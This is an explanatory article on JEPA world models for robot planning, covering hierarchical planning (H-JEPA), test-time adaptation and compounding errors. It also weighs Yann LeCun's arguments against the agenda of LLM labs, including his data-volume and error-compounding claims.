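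*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), from researchers at Meta, applies the method to everyday video, whereas most earlier work used games and robot recordings. Everyday video is harder because it contains people, animals, vehicles and moving cameras, which don't share a body or a set of controls. The researchers compared two ways of limiting the code. Vector quantization, the common one, makes the network choose from a fixed list of codes and failed to capture the variety of real actions. Codes that can vary continuously, within limits, did better.

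The videos don't all show the same kind of body, so the codes mostly describe changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. A code is closer to "something on the left moves up" than to "the hand lifts the cup".

A robot can't carry out such a code directly, so the researchers trained a small network, the controller, to translate known actions into codes. As before, the planner proposes real movements, but now the controller turns each one into a code before the world model predicts the result. On their planning tasks, this method did about as well as models trained with the true actions from the start.

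The method needs fewer labelled recordings, but it still needs some because the controller has to learn from examples in which the robot's actions are known. It matches the ordinary models, which is not yet a reason to switch. Its appeal is that there is much more ordinary video than labelled recordings, but it is not yet known whether training on more of that video would produce a better planner.

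## Where does planning with these models break down?

Most of the robot tests so far involved short movements, or longer tasks that a person had divided into stages. Without those stages, planners fail much more often as the goal gets further away. Recent experiments suggest that prediction error is only part of the problem.

### Errors that compound

In a rollout, each prediction is the input to the next, so an early error affects everything after it. Suppose a model misplaces a cup by 1 mm at every step and also multiplies the error it started with by a factor g. After n steps, the error in millimetres is:

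eₙ = 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹

| Growth factor g | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m |

A gripper might still catch a cup that is a centimetre from its predicted position, but not one that is a metre away. Whether a prediction error shrinks or grows, and by how much, depends on the physics. A groove that guides a block reduces the error, while a push slightly off-centre can spin the block and make the error much larger.

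*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured how prediction error grows in a released world model, in which each step covers five actions. After one step, the model's error was 6.6% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. This ratio rose to 9.0% after five steps, 15.2% after ten and 18.9% after fifteen. Assuming that nothing moves also gets less accurate over time, so the model's absolute error probably grew faster than the ratio. The predictions were still useful at fifteen steps, but the planner looked only five steps ahead for goals twenty steps away.

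Looking further ahead can help, even though prediction errors build up. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested predictors built on V-JEPA 2.1 with rollouts as long as the distance to the target. The predictors reliably ranked an expert's actions above the alternatives at distances up to at least twenty steps. For the same amount of computation, longer rollouts also raised success more than replanning from new camera images did.

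Another remedy is to avoid chaining predictions. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trains one predictor to predict the result of a whole action sequence, of any length, directly from the current state. This improved on LeWorldModel by 13% on average. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists further options, including hierarchies that return regularly to observed states and planners that account for uncertainty.

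Subgoals can make a much larger difference. In *FF-JEPA* (2026), LeWorldModel with ordinary CEM search reached 3.52% of goals 75 steps away, and 91.80% when a second network proposed subgoals.

### Close in the picture, far apart in steps

Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be a centimetre apart in the image but 40 steps apart through the door. If their representations are also close, a planner that reduces the distance between the agent's representation and the goal's may move the agent up to the wall and leave it stuck there.

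*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes LeWorldModel's training to correct this. The method, RC-aux, replaces one-step prediction with rollouts of several steps. It then trains a small extra network to estimate R, the probability that one state can lead to another within h steps. The labels come from the recordings. If a state appears eight steps after another, the pair counts as reachable for h = 10 but not for h = 5. The network therefore has to learn how many steps separate two states, not just whether they come from the same recording.

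The planner can also use this estimate to discount the ordinary distance cost:

C = C_distance × max(m, 1 − λR)

Here λ sets the strength of the discount and m is a small minimum. If λ is 0.85, a path with a distance cost of 2 and a 10% chance of reaching the goal in time has a total cost of 1.83. A path with a distance cost of 4 and a 90% chance has a total cost of 0.94, so the planner selects it.

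The largest gain came on Wall, where an agent has to find a door:

| Version of LeWorldModel | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, continued for longer | 52.8% |
| Reachability training only | 60.0% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 69.6% |
| Both | 74.8% |
| Both, with R also used in planning | 83.6% |

Multi-step prediction helped more than reachability training, so distance was not the only problem even here. In a similar task with two rooms, success rose from 88.8% to 98.0%. It rose by 3 to 4 points in two other tasks and did not improve on Push-T. DINO-WM had already reached 96% on Wall with a pretrained encoder and no reachability training, so how severe the problem is also depends on the encoder.

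The labels can overstate how far apart two points are, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent in the training data wandered for 40 steps between two nearby points, RC-aux treats them as 40 steps apart unless another recording contains a shorter route.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, instead train the distance itself to reflect the number of steps to the goal. They borrow the value function from reinforcement learning, which gives the total future cost from a state. If every step before the goal costs 1 and later costs shrink by a factor γ per step, a state n steps away should be at this distance from the goal:

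d = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹

The training loss compares each state with the next one in a recording. It gives more weight to evidence of a quicker route, so the distance reflects the better routes in the data more than the average route. The most successful version also lets the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A.

The team, which includes LeCun, tested this in a room divided by a wall and in small mazes with layouts that were not in the training data. Success rates improved on the best ordinary JEPA in each case, rising from 55% to 71% in the wall task with short steps, from 89% to 96% with longer steps, and from 54% to 63% in the mazes.

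These encoders learned only from the value loss, and the team trained the predictor afterwards. Adding JEPA's prediction loss to the encoder's training lowered success in all three tests. This is some evidence against the idea that learning to predict by itself produces a good space for planning. The team expects prediction to help more in random environments, where their value loss is biased.

Planning toward distant goals remains difficult. If the discount factor γ is 0.98, covering the last ten steps to the goal reduces the learned distance by 9.1, but moving from 110 steps away to 100 reduces it by only 1.2. A small error in the learned distance can hide that smaller change. Destrade and colleagues suggest using a hierarchy to capture longer distances.

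### The cost of search

The number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step. With only three choices per step, there are 243 five-step plans and about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans.

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this search with a trained network. The network proposes five blocks of five actions and runs them through a frozen LeWorldModel. It then revises the plan three times, using the predicted states and their distances from the goal. The initial plan and three revisions need 4 × 5 = 20 predictions, while the CEM planner in the comparison needs 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000. Planning time fell by a smaller factor, between 3 and 49, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's candidates at once.

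An earlier training objective rewarded the network for reaching the goal at the end of the five blocks. But the system carried out only the first block before replanning, and each replan pushed the deadline back, so the agent often kept approaching the goal without arriving. The team fixed this by training the network to reach the goal when the recorded trajectory did, then stay there.

CEM may suffer from the same effect. On Push-T, it succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block, but 90% when it carried out all five blocks.

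LePlanner reached 100% on two simulated tasks and 92% on moving a cube. The headline 98% on Push-T is the best of eleven sets of 50 trials, and the average was 94.5%. All the goals were 25 actions away, so these results show that planning can be much faster, but not that it can reach much more distant goals.

### When the table changes colour

Researchers usually freeze a world model after training. In May 2026, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduced a shared test platform that lets researchers change the appearance and physics of simulated environments. The team, which includes LeCun and Balestriero, trained several planners on the same expert recordings of Push-T, then changed one visual property at a time without retraining.

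| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Agent's colour | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Block's colour | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Agent's size | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Block's size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Agent's shape | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Block's shape | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Changing the background colour, which doesn't affect the physics, cut LeWorldModel's success to about an eighth. DINO-WM's success fell only a little when the agent or block changed colour, perhaps because its encoder had learned from more varied images, but it was already low before the change.

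The scores in the first row are already much lower than the 94% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM on the platform's standard Push-T test. The difference is probably due to the starting positions and goals, which the standard test takes from expert recordings. If so, these planners also depend on situations similar to those an expert would create.

Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors in successful and failed plans, using 256 attempts at each of four levels of difference from the training data. The errors largely overlapped, so a low prediction error is poor evidence that a plan will work.

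*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to changed conditions by continuing to train it during the task. The system carries out the first part of its plan and compares the result with its prediction. It then uses the five most recent movements to make one small correction to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and plans again. If a new block slides 3 cm when the model predicted 5 cm, the correction makes the model predict a shorter slide next time. The method needs no labels or rewards, and it added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan in the timed tests.

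In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, updating the predictor's last layer raised success from 53.3% to 66.0%, and updating the first layer instead raised it to 78.7%. With unfamiliar block shapes, updating nearly doubled success. It also helped when training data was scarce. Updating a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape raised its success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a model trained on 16 times as many recordings but not updated reached 43.5%.

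AdaJEPA's gains were modest when the movable block or the fixed reference block turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart. AdaJEPA can't easily add a distinction that the encoder never learned, and it can't prevent the first bad push because it learns from the results of pushes. It also discards its corrections after each attempt.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps training the model throughout the test period. Across eight changes in physical behaviour, its average planning score was 0.571, against 0.267 for a frozen model. However, JEPA-TTT relies on reducing prediction error, which may not improve planning. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) therefore proposes updates that also take the task into account.

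### How H-JEPA divides a plan

Hierarchical planning could ease several of these problems because it covers a long period with fewer predictions and gives the lower planner a nearby target. The October paper by Zhang and colleagues is the first to fully test LeCun's version, in which each level has its own representation space.

The lowest level is a LeWorldModel. Each higher level takes every second representation from the level below and encodes it again. A small network compresses the actions between one of these representations and the next into a single **macro-action**. In the simulated tests, one prediction covers 5 actions at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4.

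Every level learns to predict its own next representation, with SIGReg to prevent collapse. The levels train together, so errors at the top also adjust the encoders below.

Planning starts at the top. Suppose a three-level system has to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze:

1. Each level encodes the current observation and the goal image.
2. Level 3 searches for macro-actions that bring its last predicted state close to the goal.
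3. The first state in that plan, 20 actions ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 2.
4. Level 2 plans towards this subgoal and passes the first state in its own plan, 10 actions ahead, to level 1.
5. Level 1 searches for the motor commands that reach that state. The robot carries out ten of them, and the whole system plans again.

The levels use different spaces, so the planner has to translate before it can compare them. The cost for level 1 is:

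C₁ = ‖E₂(ŝ₁) − ŝ₂‖²

Here ŝ₁ is the state that level 1 predicts, ŝ₂ is the subgoal from level 2, and E₂ is level 2's encoder. If E₂ ignores the exact position of the legs, level 1 can use any leg movements that bring the body to the right place. All levels search by following gradients instead of using CEM.

### From 18% to 73%

In Visual AntMaze, a robot with eight motorised joints receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and measurements of its own body. The goals were three maze cells away, a distance an expert covers in about 82 steps, and the robot had 350 steps to get there. Each figure below is an average over three trained models on 50 tasks.

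| Levels | AntMaze | Four rooms | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 81.3% | 47.3% | 45.3% |
| 3 | **73.3%** | **96.0%** | **60.0%** | 17.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 0.7% |

The three-level planner raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation. *CriticJEPA* reran H-JEPA on the AntMaze tasks, and H-JEPA succeeded in 67.6% of 450 attempts, close to the original figure.

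HWM, the April system that plans at several timescales in a single representation space, is a more demanding baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the same code and data. It did better than LeWorldModel in all four environments, so dividing a task in time helps even without new representations. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM on AntMaze and did moderately better on Cube. The two performed similarly in the four rooms and on Push-T.

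Most of the gain on AntMaze came from combining more abstract distances with subgoals. The distances alone contributed little. When the team planned with only level 1 but measured distance in level 3's space, the three-level model succeeded 22.0% of the time.

Three levels may not be necessary either. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) replaced HWM's search for subgoals with a trained network. With only two levels, success on AntMaze rose from 35.3% to 71.1%, although the test conditions differed from those in the H-JEPA paper. The H-JEPA comparisons in simulation also leave out methods trained with rewards, so they don't show how H-JEPA ranks among maze-solving methods in general.

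#### Why more levels can hurt

The extra levels failed badly on Push-T, probably for lack of suitable training data. A three-level model needs unbroken recordings of at least 61 steps, and a four-level model needs 121. Push-T recordings average about 125 steps, so the four-level model had only 14% as many training clips as LeWorldModel. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds another explanation, that one top-level step covers half the episode and skips important contacts between the agent and the block.

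The type of training data matters too. In a two-level AntMaze test with separately trained levels, the success rate was 67% when level 1 learned from random exploration and level 2 from purposeful journeys, but 2% when the data was swapped.

#### What the upper levels leave out

On AntMaze, the upper levels gradually lost information about the robot's leg positions but kept its location. In the four rooms, they lost information about a distracting dot that moved at random. These results are good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting further ahead can teach a model to discard detail.

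The second level discarded much information only where some parts of the scene changed at least three times as fast as others. In Push-T, Cube and recordings of real robot arms, the fastest parts changed at most 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, and the second level discarded little. H-JEPA still did better than HWM on Cube and the robot-arm recordings, so separate representation spaces seem to help even when the second level discards little.

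The problem of fixed backgrounds also returned with the real-robot recordings from Droid, and the encoder's representations left out the arm. Planning failed until the team added a loss that trains the model to predict the action from two successive representations.

No robot carried out the resulting plans. Instead, the team compared each planned path with a human operator's path in 16 clips of about seven seconds. A score of 100% represents the operator's path, and 0% represents no movement. Planning at two levels scored higher than planning at one. But when the team checked this measure in the Cube simulation, most plans with adequate scores failed to grasp the cube.

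### How far is this from a trip to Paris?

The simulated goals in the H-JEPA paper are at most a few hundred actions away, and the Cube tasks allow only 30 steps. A trip from New York to Paris, LeCun's example, would take about 432,000 muscle commands. If each new level doubled the timescale, as in these experiments, a planner would need about 15 levels to cover the trip in five or six top-level steps. The paper's formula for clip length would require each training example to be an unbroken recording of nearly seven hours. Larger jumps in timescale would require fewer levels, but the top level would still need long recordings. In the existing tests, adding a fourth level lowered success in every environment.

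*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) extends planning to longer tasks by having the planner choose sequences of complete skills, such as moving one block onto another. A separate policy turns each skill into 256 control steps, and a world model trained in the same way as LeWorldModel predicts the result of the whole skill at once. In simulated block tasks, the best version succeeded more than 90% of the time when a task needed up to six skills. Success declined in longer tasks, which needed up to 14, because the search failed to find good sequences even though the world model was still accurate enough.

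That version received the positions of all the blocks instead of camera images, and it learned from demonstrations that people had divided into skills and labelled. A version without labels did as well on single skills, but kept only half to three-quarters of that success on tasks needing two to five skills. According to Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, much of the difference came from hand-written rules specifying which skills the planner could use at each moment.

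## How does the agenda differ from that of the LLM labs?

Towards the end of his Brown slides, LeCun tells other scientists not to work on LLMs if they are interested in human-level AI. He was milder in July at the RAISE Summit in Paris, where he argued that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are betting that LLMs will lead to it, with more training and better tools.

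AMI Labs and the LLM labs both train large networks to predict part of the data from the rest. They differ mainly in what the network predicts and how the system uses those predictions to choose actions.

| | JEPA world models | LLM labs |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The representation of a hidden or later part of the data | The next token, then answers and actions that earn a reward |
| Main data | Video and sensor readings, plus a smaller set of recordings with actions | Text and code, increasingly with images and sound, then practice on tasks |
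| How an action comes about | A planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a low cost | The model writes tokens, usually after written reasoning, and reads the results of the tools it uses |
| Reinforcement learning | A last resort, to correct the world model or critic | A main stage of training |
| Compute for one large model | About 7 GPU-years (V-JEPA 2) | About 3,500 GPU-years (Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024) |
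| Products | None from AMI by late 2026 | Chatbots and coding agents already on sale |

The compute figures are rough. The first is based on the V-JEPA 2 paper's estimate of the compute it saved, and the second on the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta reports for Llama 3.1. But the gap, a factor of about 500, is too large to be explained by how the compute was counted, and LLM labs have used more compute since 2024.

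The paths to products differ just as much. An LLM lab can sell each model while it trains the next, so customers pay for part of the research. AMI has only its investors' money. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that AMI had about a dozen staff. But according to LeCun's slides, it aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems" in the long run.

### Do LLM agents only react?

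LeCun's slides divide AI agents into System 1 and System 2, which correspond to Mode 1 and Mode 2 in his 2022 paper. System 1 agents react without predicting what an action will do, while System 2 agents plan with a world model. He puts LLM agents in System 1 and AMI's in System 2.

System 1 fairly describes an early chatbot that answered at once, but not the reasoning models that LLM labs have released since late 2024. If someone asks such a model to fix a program, it may write out two possible causes of the bug, reject one, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again. This is a search in text and on a real computer rather than in a representation space.

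The model learns to reason well through reinforcement learning. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the tokens of the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. The model doesn't have to be shown the right line of reasoning. Over many problems, it learns which habits lead to success, such as checking its work.

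LeCun co-authored a more accurate description two weeks before the Brown lecture. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote that LLMs with "thinking" tokens can learn to switch between quick responses and search that requires more computation.

A JEPA planner still differs from an LLM agent in that it always predicts the outcome of a plan and scores it with an explicit cost function before acting. An LLM agent may do something similar in words, but nothing forces it to, and it often just tries an action and looks at the result. That is fine in software, where a failed test does little harm, but a robot that pushes a cup to see what happens may break it.

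### Has a four-year-old seen more data than an LLM?

LeCun's best-known argument is a sum. He takes an LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each:

3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumes two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

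57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that human-level AI needs real-world data, because text covers too little of what there is to learn.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes measure the size of a recording, not how much anyone can learn from it. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes. LeCun notes on another slide that an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, each taking 5,000 measurements a second. At one byte per measurement, a single aircraft would take a little over eight days to produce as much data as the LLM's training text.

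Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already a summary of what people noticed and thought worth writing down. If vision could be compressed a hundredfold and text eightfold without losing anything important, the compressed text would be about ten times as large as the compressed visual data. These factors are illustrative, but any realistic choice would change the result by far more than the roughly 20% difference between LeCun's totals. Blind children are also a problem for the argument, since they receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason.

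LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, because self-supervised learning works by finding what one part of the data reveals about another. A model can learn nothing from pure noise, which has no repetition. This is a good reply, but LeCun would have to give up the claim that the byte count settles the question.

V-JEPA 2 is a more direct test. It trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it cannot do most of what the child can. Either the model learns much less from each hour, or passive video lacks something that the child gets by choosing where to look and what to touch. Both explanations are compatible with LeCun's view that text isn't enough, but neither suggests that the amount of data is the main obstacle.

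### Do errors pile up with every token?

LeCun has argued for years that an LLM's errors multiply as it writes. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, this probability is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), a position paper LeCun co-wrote, repeats the argument. It cites one of his 2024 slides for the claim that errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

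The formula assumes that errors are permanent and independent, with the same probability at every token whatever came before. In practice, most tokens in a long answer are easy, a few decisions matter a great deal, and a model can correct its earlier mistakes.

Allowing for corrections changes the result completely. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability e at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it gets back on track with probability c at each token. In the long run, it is on track for this share of the time:

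c / (c + e)

With e at 0.1% and c at 5%, the share is 98%, and it doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. Outside checks help too. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a computer can verify the result, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose such a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model succeeds half the time. Under LeCun's formula, e, the chance of a fatal error at each token, would have to be about 0.0007%, or one in 144,000. More plausibly, the models make many errors and fix most of them.

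LeCun presents compounding error as a built-in flaw of LLMs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organisation METR, partly supports his argument, since it found that models fail more often on longer tasks. But it also found that the length of task a model completes half the time had doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly 50 minutes in early 2025. The size of the compounding error has turned out to depend heavily on training.

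JEPA planners have the same problem in their rollouts. One of LeCun's own slides describes the world model as "applied auto-regressively in representation space". The robot can correct for its earlier errors by replanning from a new camera image, much as the coding agent can by reading a test result.

### Can LLMs plan and solve new problems?

According to Tech Times, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that LLMs "can't predict the consequences of their actions" and cannot truly reason or plan. In his slides, he asks why AI can't use search to solve a problem the first time it encounters it.

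A language model has now answered a mathematical question whose answer was not in its training text, because nobody had found it. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that answers a famous open question, the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

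The models still fail on most problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%, which is a very high rate for open research problems.

Mathematics and programming suit LLMs because the whole task fits in text and a computer can check the result. Freelance work is messier. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still falls short on most projects, but an agent that could only react would have little chance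 of succeeding on the rest.

LeCun's claim is therefore wrong about LLMs in general, but the narrower claim that they are bad at predicting the physical results of physical actions still holds. This is consistent with another remark he made to MIT Technology Review, that LLMs are "limited to the discrete world of text", although current models also accept images.

### Do LLMs contain world models?

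In several experiments, researchers have examined the internals of language models to see whether the models learn more than which words tend to follow which. If they do, LeCun's claim is harder to defend.

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict from its internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes were wrong on about 1.7% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a linear probe is enough if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

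A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal numbers to flip a disc in its representation of the board. Its predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the edited board, so the network evidently tracked the board and used that information to predict moves. Since every token is a move, the network is also a small action-conditioned world model, learned through next-token prediction.

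Othello has a simple state and exact rules. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes on Llama 2, a full-sized LLM, to recover the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events. Coordinates and dates are information about the world, but they aren't a model of how it changes.

Other results are less favorable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. The models gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads. When the team closed 1% of the streets, accuracy dropped to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes learned a better map. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer could predict the orbits of planets well without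 learning Newton's law of gravity.

Next-token prediction can produce a world model, but good predictions don't prove that it has. The same is true of JEPAs, which did almost perfectly on simple physics videos and barely better than chance on realistic ones. AMI's models do have one advantage. Their world model is a separate component that takes actions as input, whereas an LLM's knowledge of the world is mixed up with everything else it does. A planner can query AMI's world model thousands of times, and engineers can test its predictions directly.

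### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's strongest argument comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. LeCun points out in his slides that AI passes the bar exam and proves theorems, but nobody can buy a robot that clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do "without learning".

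Evidence from 2026 supports this observation. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it and its close variants right on every try. Faulty visual perception caused 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

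Household robots are much further behind. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, it planned for human operators to steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Cars have done better. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, but only within areas it has prepared for, so LeCun can still ask where his "Level-5" car is, meaning one that drives itself anywhere.

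LeCun's comparison with the ten-year-old is a little unfair. A child of that age has handled plates, cups and tables for most of a decade, so "without learning" is wrong. LeCun would probably agree, since he also attributes the teenage driver's quick progress to earlier experience.

The paradox also doesn't show that JEPA is the solution. Whatever architecture they use, robots lack recordings of actions, easy ways to practise and good hands. LLM labs made their fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check millions of attempts, but no computer can easily check whether a table is properly cleared. JEPA planners are meant to avoid this problem by searching inside a learned model. So far, the largest of them succeeds in picking up and placing an object 27% of the time when given only a photograph of the desired result.

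### The two position papers of 2026

LeCun's slides cite two papers from early 2026 that set out his alternative to the LLM labs' goals. In one, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence is a confused goal because human intelligence isn't general. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the world's best human chess player, who is weak compared with a modern chess program.

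They propose **Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence** (SAI) instead. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill rather than by how many skills it has.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's premise and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis argues that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because the two sides define "general" differently.

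Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, in practice, specialised systems will beat general ones. As they put it, the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no algorithm is best on every possible problem. But the theorem weights every conceivable problem equally, including ones with no pattern, whereas real tasks share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can help. General-purpose LLMs now write code, prove theorems and do freelance projects, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. The researchers could answer that many large models send each input to specialised parts of the network, which they count as specialisation. With a definition that broad, their claim is compatible with almost any successful system.

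The paper recommends self-supervised learning and world models for fast adaptation, without requiring JEPA. It doesn't compare how quickly JEPAs and LLMs learn new tasks, which is the relevant test under its own definition.

Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI systems lack the ability to switch on their own between learning from observation (System A) and learning from action (System B). A toddler with a new toy does this freely, watching another child, then shaking the toy, then asking an adult. In AI, engineers make these decisions. They choose the data and run a long stage of next-token prediction (System A), then a separate stage of reinforcement learning (System B). After release, the model learns "essentially nothing".

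Their remedy is a third component, **System M**, which uses signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to control when the agent explores, plans, acts or learns. For example, if a robot's predictions suddenly got worse on a wet table, System M could start a period of careful experiments, store the results and use them to update the world model. System M is a more detailed version of the configurator from LeCun's 2022 design, but it is still only a sketch.

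Dupoux and colleagues propose to build it with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated agent learns throughout its life under a fixed System M. In the outer loop, an evolution-like search adjusts the agents' starting parameters, including those of System M, based on how well the agents did over their lives. Each lifetime gives the search a single data point, so it might need millions of lifetimes. They think fully autonomous learning of this kind is probably decades away.

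The paper's criticism applies to JEPAs as much as to LLMs. Researchers normally freeze a JEPA world model after training, and even AdaJEPA discards its corrections after each attempt. The paper is also more favourable to reinforcement learning than LeCun, whose slides advise scientists to abandon it in favour of model-predictive control. The paper says reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of trials and well-specified rewards, but credits it with finding truly new solutions. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the paper's view of reinforcement learning is more accurate than LeCun's.

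### Adding JEPA to a language model

LeCun accepts that generative prediction works well for text. Dinh and Vo (2026) explain in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* why the plain JEPA recipe doesn't. In "she put the cup on the ___", the missing word could be "table", "shelf" or "floor". As with the car at the fork, a JEPA trained with squared error predicts the average of the three representations, which may not correspond to any word. Giving all three words similar representations lowers the loss further but leads towards collapse. An LLM avoids the problem by giving each word its own probability.

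One experiment compared a text version of I-JEPA, trained on 100,000 sentences, with an image version trained on 100,000 photographs. The text model's representations collapsed, and the same pattern appeared with five different samples of sentences. The image model remained stable. The runs were short and used a learning schedule chosen to make any collapse easy to observe, so they don't rule out a working text JEPA of this type.

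Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) avoid the problem in *LLM-JEPA* by keeping the ordinary LLM loss and adding a JEPA term:

L = L_LLM + λ · d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

The text and the code are two versions of the same thing, such as an English description of a search pattern and the formal expression that computers use for it. Enc is the LLM's internal representation of each. Pred is also the LLM, which processes up to four extra tokens at the end of the text before the comparison. The distance d is based on the angle between the two representations, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Predicting tokens well did not alone reduce this distance, and adding the new term did not make token prediction worse.

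| Task | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to search patterns | Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Completing a scene (HellaSwag) | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3 1.7B | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 13.9% | 15.0% |

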